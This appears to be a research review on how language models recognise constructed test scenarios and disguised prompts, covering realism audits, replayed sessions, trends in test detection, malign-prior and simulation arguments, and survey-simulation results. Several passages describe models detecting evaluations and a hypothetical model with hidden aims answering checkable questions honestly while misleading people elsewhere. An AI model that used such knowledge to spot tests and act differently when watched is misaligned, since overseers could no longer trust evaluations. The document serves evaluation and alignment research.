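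Revising for realism also made the audits serve their purpose less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for how well an audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other models. GPT-5.5's criticism mentioned the scenario's specific aim about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained when the researchers counted only the scenarios that had kept to their purpose. A prompt writer could have the same problem, since the most realistic minutes of a small association might record only that everybody agreed, which may not serve the prompt's purpose.

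In a separate experiment on coding tasks, the researchers ran the tested model inside the real software people use it with. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. They then recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message, but neither the real software nor repeated revision brought either model's win rate up to 20%. The task in each pair was the same, so the judges must have detected the invented environment.

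### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to invent as little of the context as possible. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two such projects from 2026. LURE, by Ivanov and Africa, replays a record of a real session with an agent and adds the test only at the end. OpenAI took the beginnings of real conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. Models suspected a test in these conversations about as often as they did in ordinary use.

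Replay works better than invention because a real conversation is already consistent. One person with one problem produced all of it, so the error messages match the code and the user gets impatient when a real user would. Someone inventing a transcript has to create all of these connections deliberately and can get any of them wrong. Replay also requires less invented text. At the illustrative leak of 0.01 nats per token used earlier, an invented transcript of 5,000 tokens would carry 50 nats of evidence that it was constructed, while a replayed one with 200 new tokens at the end would carry 2.

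Replay can only supply situations that somebody has recorded, which excludes most of the high-stakes ones. A replayed conversation also contains the replies of the model that originally took part. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real coding sessions, and all six rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. The effect remained when the judge's own model regenerated up to the last nine messages.

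The equivalent of replay for a base model is to take real minutes and change only the last item, as described earlier. The minutes have to be unpublished or very recent, because a model trained on them may reproduce the original ending. Almost anyone except the clerk of a water users' association would have trouble getting such minutes.

### False alarms

Models also mistake real use for tests. When Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it sometimes confidently classified the first author's own coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, which is one reason the researchers preferred comparing pairs of transcripts.

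They then had it compare real transcripts with each other. It rated harmful requests the least realistic, conversations with people in unusual or vulnerable situations more realistic, and coding sessions the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. But when Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded to harmful requests from real users without being asked about realism, they mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time.

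The bias is a sensible inference from experience. If most of the shutdown threats a model has encountered came from researchers, it should predict that the next one probably does too, and it will be wrong in the rare real case. By the same reasoning, a base model could mistake a genuine document for a machine context. A real FAQ page, with its tidy questions and answers, looks much like the synthetic question-answer pairs in recent training data.

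A forged document may fail because of its genre rather than its wording. To check, a prompt writer could cut off some genuine documents of the same kind at a similar point and see how often the model continues them as exchanges with a machine. If this happens in 5% of continuations of genuine minutes and 6% of continuations of forged ones, improving the forgery would make little difference, and a different kind of document would help more.

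### The trend

Only comparisons within a single study can show clearly whether stronger models are better at recognizing constructed contexts, because the choice of transcripts, questions and judge can affect scores more than a new generation of models does.

| Study and measure | Weaker or older models first |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: AUROC, Anthropic models | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues: AUROC, OpenAI models | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
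| Li and colleagues: AUROC, Google models | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues: win rate of standard audits | Haiku 4.5 66%, Sonnet 4.6 12%, Opus 4.7 3% |
| Souly and colleagues: responses that mention a possible test | Sonnet 4.5 36.3%, Opus 4.5 preview 17.1% |

When researchers ask them directly, stronger models recognise constructed transcripts more reliably. The Anthropic comparisons mix newer models with larger ones, so they can't separate the effects of recency and size. For the win rates, each model also judged audits of itself, so the audits differed between judges. This probably matters little, because Kissane and colleagues found that the win rate depended heavily on the judge and hardly at all on the model under test.

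When Souly and colleagues asked the two models in the last row to pick out the tests, the Opus 4.5 preview did at least as well as Sonnet 4.5, and 2 to 3 percentage points better on some tasks. It mentioned tests half as often, though, so the last row seems to point the other way, and anyone who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that the newer one was easier to fool.

How often a model suspects it is being tested also means little unless we know how often it suspects this in ordinary sessions. If a model suspected a test in 90% of tests and 45% of ordinary sessions, its suspicion would only double the odds that a session is a test. If the rate in ordinary sessions were 1%, its suspicion would multiply those odds by 90.

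The trend probably extends to base models to some degree, because part of the ability comes from knowing what real text looks like, which models learn in pretraining. How far it extends is uncertain, because the probe experiments used base models with at most 32 billion parameters and tested them on chats and benchmark questions, not on forged documents.

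## Can a predictor that knows it is being prompted still give the wanted prediction?

If strong models come to recognise most disguised prompts, users have to hope that recognition does little harm. A person can predict what a drainage committee would say about a new pipeline without believing that the committee has met. Similarly, a predictor might infer that a stranger typed the Marram Fen minutes into a model and still predict what Mr Stannard would say if they were real. Hubinger and colleagues find this more promising than disguise and call it "at least quite plausible", but they are unsure whether training would produce it.

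### Two rules that fit the same training data

Once a model has recognised a prompt, it could follow either of two rules:

wanted: P(next | this text turned up in the training data)

unwanted: P(next | somebody typed this text into a model)

Under the unwanted rule, the model predicts the rest of the prompt. Under the wanted rule, it bases its prediction on where the text would have come from if the developer's crawler had collected it. In an earlier example, the odds that a page of minutes in the training data is a disguised prompt were about 1 to 160,000. A model following the wanted rule would use those odds even if it were certain that it was being prompted. The rule wouldn't help with a bare question with a word limit, though, because most such texts in the training data are prompts too.

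Pretraining data can't determine which of the two rules a model learns. Every text the model saw in pretraining was in the training data and nobody was querying the model, so a model following either rule could make the same predictions on every document. The rules give different predictions only when a user prompts the model. *Training goals for large language models*, a forum post written under Hubinger's mentorship, argues more generally that no amount of text fully determines what a model should predict for a new prompt. The prediction also depends on the model's inductive bias, which is the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others that also fit the data.

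According to the post, prompts that resemble the training data are more promising. Developers usually train on each document only once, so the model is nearly always predicting text it hasn't seen before, and it does this well on average. A prompt that could pass for another training document should therefore get an ordinary prediction. In practice this is close to disguising the prompt, but the purpose is to keep the model on the kind of text it was trained to predict. The post also warns against describing very improbable events. An error of one in a million in the model's probabilities is harmless in most predictions, but it could double the weight of one explanation for a one-in-a-million event.

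### What the model takes its camera to be

Hubinger and colleagues think the choice between the rules is likely to depend on how the model represents its camera, the process that produced its training data. It might represent the camera as one physical process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". That representation could leave details uncertain, including when the crawl ended, but it would cover only processes of that kind. Text newly typed into a chat window never went through that camera, so the model's output wouldn't be a prediction of how that text continues.

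Alternatively, the model might treat the source of its data as another unknown and consider any data stream that fits the text. Its prediction would then be a weighted average over possible cameras, such as a web crawl or a log of queries to a commercial model. If the text looks like a query, the log gets most of the weight and the model predicts more of the query, as the unwanted rule would. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of model a general inductor. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

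They suspect that a general inductor is the simplest kind of predictor to learn, which is a problem if training favours simple solutions. A model with a physical camera must also store which kinds of source count. Developers might reduce this extra complexity by collecting data as simply as possible. Recent training mixes have become more complicated, combining a web crawl with rephrased web pages and other models' reasoning traces, which makes the camera harder to represent.

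No experiment seems to have shown which kind of camera a current model has. Hubinger and colleagues expect that finding out will require interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

### Anthropic capture

With an open-ended camera, the text could also come from stranger sources than a query log, such as a simulation in which somebody runs a copy of the predictor and feeds it data that have matched the real world so far. In anthropic capture, the model assigns a high probability to its data coming from such a simulation, so it predicts what the simulators would show it next. A future AI with bad aims could run these simulations to influence the real model's predictions.

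*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* gives an example in which humanity is in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation. Humanity asks an honest oracle which choice its president will approve of ten years later, going to war or giving in. Humans would win by any ordinary calculation, so the answer should be war. But simulating an oracle at a momentous decision takes few resources, so the oracle reasons that there may be millions of simulated oracles for each real one, and that it is probably simulated. The aliens' values seem more common in the universe than human ones, so it reasons that the simulators probably favour the aliens and would probably show a disapproving president after a war. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

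The post argues that people can avoid this problem by weighting outcomes by their importance, since a decision matters far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute. A predictor trained only for accuracy doesn't weight outcomes this way.

Changing the wording of the prompt can't rule out a simulation, because a simulator can copy any text that could appear in the real world. An unremarkable prompt may be about equally likely in the real world and in a simulation, which leaves the odds unchanged. An improbable prompt can raise the odds of a simulation, just as it can raise the odds of an AI author. Setting the document in the past makes a powerful AI author less likely, but not a simulation, because a simulation can be set at any date.

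The underlying argument comes from Paul Christiano. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents it for Solomonoff induction, where some of the short programs that fit the data describe other universes whose inhabitants have a reason to alter what their simulations show. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* grants it some credence, because Solomonoff induction doesn't allow for the predictor itself running on a computer, but with many reservations. In the comments, one reader pointed out that such a predictor's total error is limited, so a hypothesis that often predicted badly would lose its weight. Another replied that a hostile simulator could predict everything correctly until the one occasion that mattered.

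Language models may be less vulnerable to simulation hypotheses than the ideal inductor. *Training goals for large language models* explains that a simulation hypothesis gains its advantage by singling out one stream of observations, whereas a language model has to continue any prompt. On the other hand, a good model of text already represents scheming people, so representing one more may take little extra. A language model may still never devote capacity to the simulation hypothesis, since doing so wouldn't improve its training score. Hubinger and colleagues consider this possible, but note that a model that learned a very general search over explanations would include simulations as a side effect.

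This is all theoretical, and even *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* concedes that it probably won't matter in practice for some time. Query logs and chat transcripts are a more immediate problem for prompt writers because they are in the training data.

### Asking openly for a prediction of people

No study seems to have checked whether a base model that has detected a prompt still predicts the document. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to predict survey answers and behaviour, where researchers can compare the predictions with what people said or did.

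In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison. They took 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans, each with four possible answers, and used three base models and their tuned versions to try to recover the share of people who chose each answer. They did this for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

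In one method, the model answered repeatedly as a single participant, and another model sorted the free-text replies into the four options. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the tuned models were told to simulate a participant. In the other method, the researchers openly asked each model for the percentages. The table shows the total variation distance between the predicted and real answers, averaged over the public and the six groups. A distance of 0.2 means a fifth of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones.

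| Model | Base, continuing an interview | Base, asked for percentages | Tuned, playing a participant | Tuned, asked for percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.223 | 0.427 | 0.185 |

Having a tuned model play a participant was by far the worst method. The sensible choices are a base model continuing an interview and a tuned model giving percentages. The tuned model was more accurate for Qwen and the larger Olmo, but less accurate for the smaller Olmo. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, scored 0.142 when asked for percentages.

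Giving all four answers equal shares would score 0.271, so the interviews were only slightly better than that by this measure. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a prediction less if it is close to the right answer on an ordered scale, scoring 0.415 to 0.457 compared with 0.582 for equal shares. Percentages from the tuned model still scored better than the interviews for the same two model families.

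The base models' results are the most relevant to whether recognition does harm. A request for percentages in a machine-readable format is plainly a query, yet two of the three base models were more accurate with it than with the interview. By Wasserstein distance, all three did better with the interview, though two only slightly. So an obvious query didn't stop these models from using much of what they had learned about people. But Olmo 3's base models trained on some instruction data, and a base model trained without it might do worse with a query. The interview method was also at a disadvantage because the model's sorting of the replies matched a human expert's only moderately well.

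A larger comparison also favours tuned models overall. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and psychological questionnaires. Their score measures how much of the distance between equal shares and the real answers a model closes:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from people / distance of equal shares from people)

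Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B from 13.3 to 27.6, but the tuned OLMo 2 7B scored −21.4, much worse than giving each option an equal share. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. However, neither kind of model received a found document. The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters and asked the tuned models for percentages.

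Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning added up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank as opinions became more divided, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. Users of a disguised prompt often care most about divided questions, since there is little need to sample 20 sets of minutes if everybody at Marram Fen would object to the meters.

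Hu and colleagues also tested Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Binz and co-authors fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5, and the ordinary tuned version of the same model scored 16.6. Both beat the base model, Centaur by preserving the spread of answers. The ordinary version did best where people agreed.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar split. Centaur ranked second at predicting how a population's answers were distributed but 18th at predicting individuals. The leading general-purpose models predicted the average answer better, but general-purpose models tended to understate how much people differ. These results suggest that a model like Centaur might estimate how often members of such associations object to a pipeline, but predict Mr Stannard himself poorly.

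### What tuning does to the spread of answers

Tuning also reduces variety in free text. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten samples from Qwen3-14B for each of 200 questions and grouped the answers by shared wording. The base version's answers formed 9.3 groups per question on average, and the tuned version's formed 3.6. Differently worded answers can make the same point, so these figures probably overstate the variety of the base model's opinions. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' survey, though, tuned models playing participants also distorted opinion, making the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as large as in reality. With the base models, the differences were about 70% of the real size.

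*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* gives an example of how an open instruction can change a reply. In a travel-planning task, each simulated user has a private list of preferences. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the real person replied that they were fine, and the base model gave the same answer. The tuned model's reply mentioned being in town for the day and wanting COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Tuned models seem to treat everything in their instructions as something to use, whereas people often leave it unmentioned.

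Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something people really write, so the model spreads its probability widely. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, so a model can score well by giving the same good answer every time. If 60% of farmers would complain about cost and 40% about mud, a predictor should produce these complaints in roughly those proportions, but a tuned model may nearly always mention cost.

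Training a model on what people prefer can also make it behave less like people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared two ways of training on the same human-written replies. One gave every reply equal weight, and the other gave more weight to the replies people preferred. The second made the model less like people, even though people had supplied both the replies and the preferences. An open request to a tuned model may therefore get the objection readers would most like to see, politely phrased and well supported. The request also reveals to the model that somebody will read the answer, which is the starting point for self-fulfilling predictions.

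A tuned model might still be a predictor of a kind. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback only adds a fixed condition to the pretrained model. They cite a result by Korbak and co-authors for training that penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained predictions. In its ideal form, such training gives

P(text after tuning) ∝ P(text before tuning) × exp(reward / β)

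where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward playing the part of evidence. But nobody chooses the condition directly. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and also "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". If the hypothesis is true, an open request for Mr Stannard's objection asks the model to predict what some such AI would say about him. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, in which the assistant character plays the survey participant, but they note that tuning may simply make the output less varied.

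Tuning may also make some people harder to predict. Even the best models in *SimBench* did very badly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, often worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to behave well interferes with these predictions. Their breakdown covers only the top five models, all tuned, so it doesn't show whether base models would have done better.

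### Combining, testing and trust

A disguised prompt and an open request can be combined. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes a "tandem", in which a base model writes several candidate replies from a natural-looking dialogue and a tuned model picks one without changing it. In task-oriented conversations, the tandem's sequences of requests and answers matched real ones better than those of any single model tested, and its replies were nearly as varied as the base model's. For the Marram Fen minutes, a tuned model could discard continuations that had turned into a story, while the base model would still write everything Mr Stannard said.

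Open requests have a practical advantage in that developers can train a model to answer them directly. With the false-fact tags that Sutradhar and Roger used, for example, the model learned to act on a stated assumption. Developers can also score open forecasts once the real outcomes are known. They can test a disguised prompt the same way, but it may stop working if the next model recognises it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, with either approach, nobody can check a prediction about a situation that never happens, and a model with hidden aims could answer the checkable questions honestly and mislead people on the rest.

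Disguising prompts may also do harm if deceiving models makes them less trustworthy or less trusting. The published arguments for this are mostly about training. Hubinger and colleagues warn that developers who train a model to say it is human are teaching it to lie to them if the model is really an agent with its own goals. *Broadening the training set for alignment* warns that training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent reasoner.

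A single forged set of minutes doesn't change the model's weights, so neither warning applies to it directly. But developers who use many forgeries and let the transcripts into later training data would teach future models that their documents are often fake. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to make their commitment to accurate source labels as obvious to the model as possible, so that it has no reason to expect false ones.
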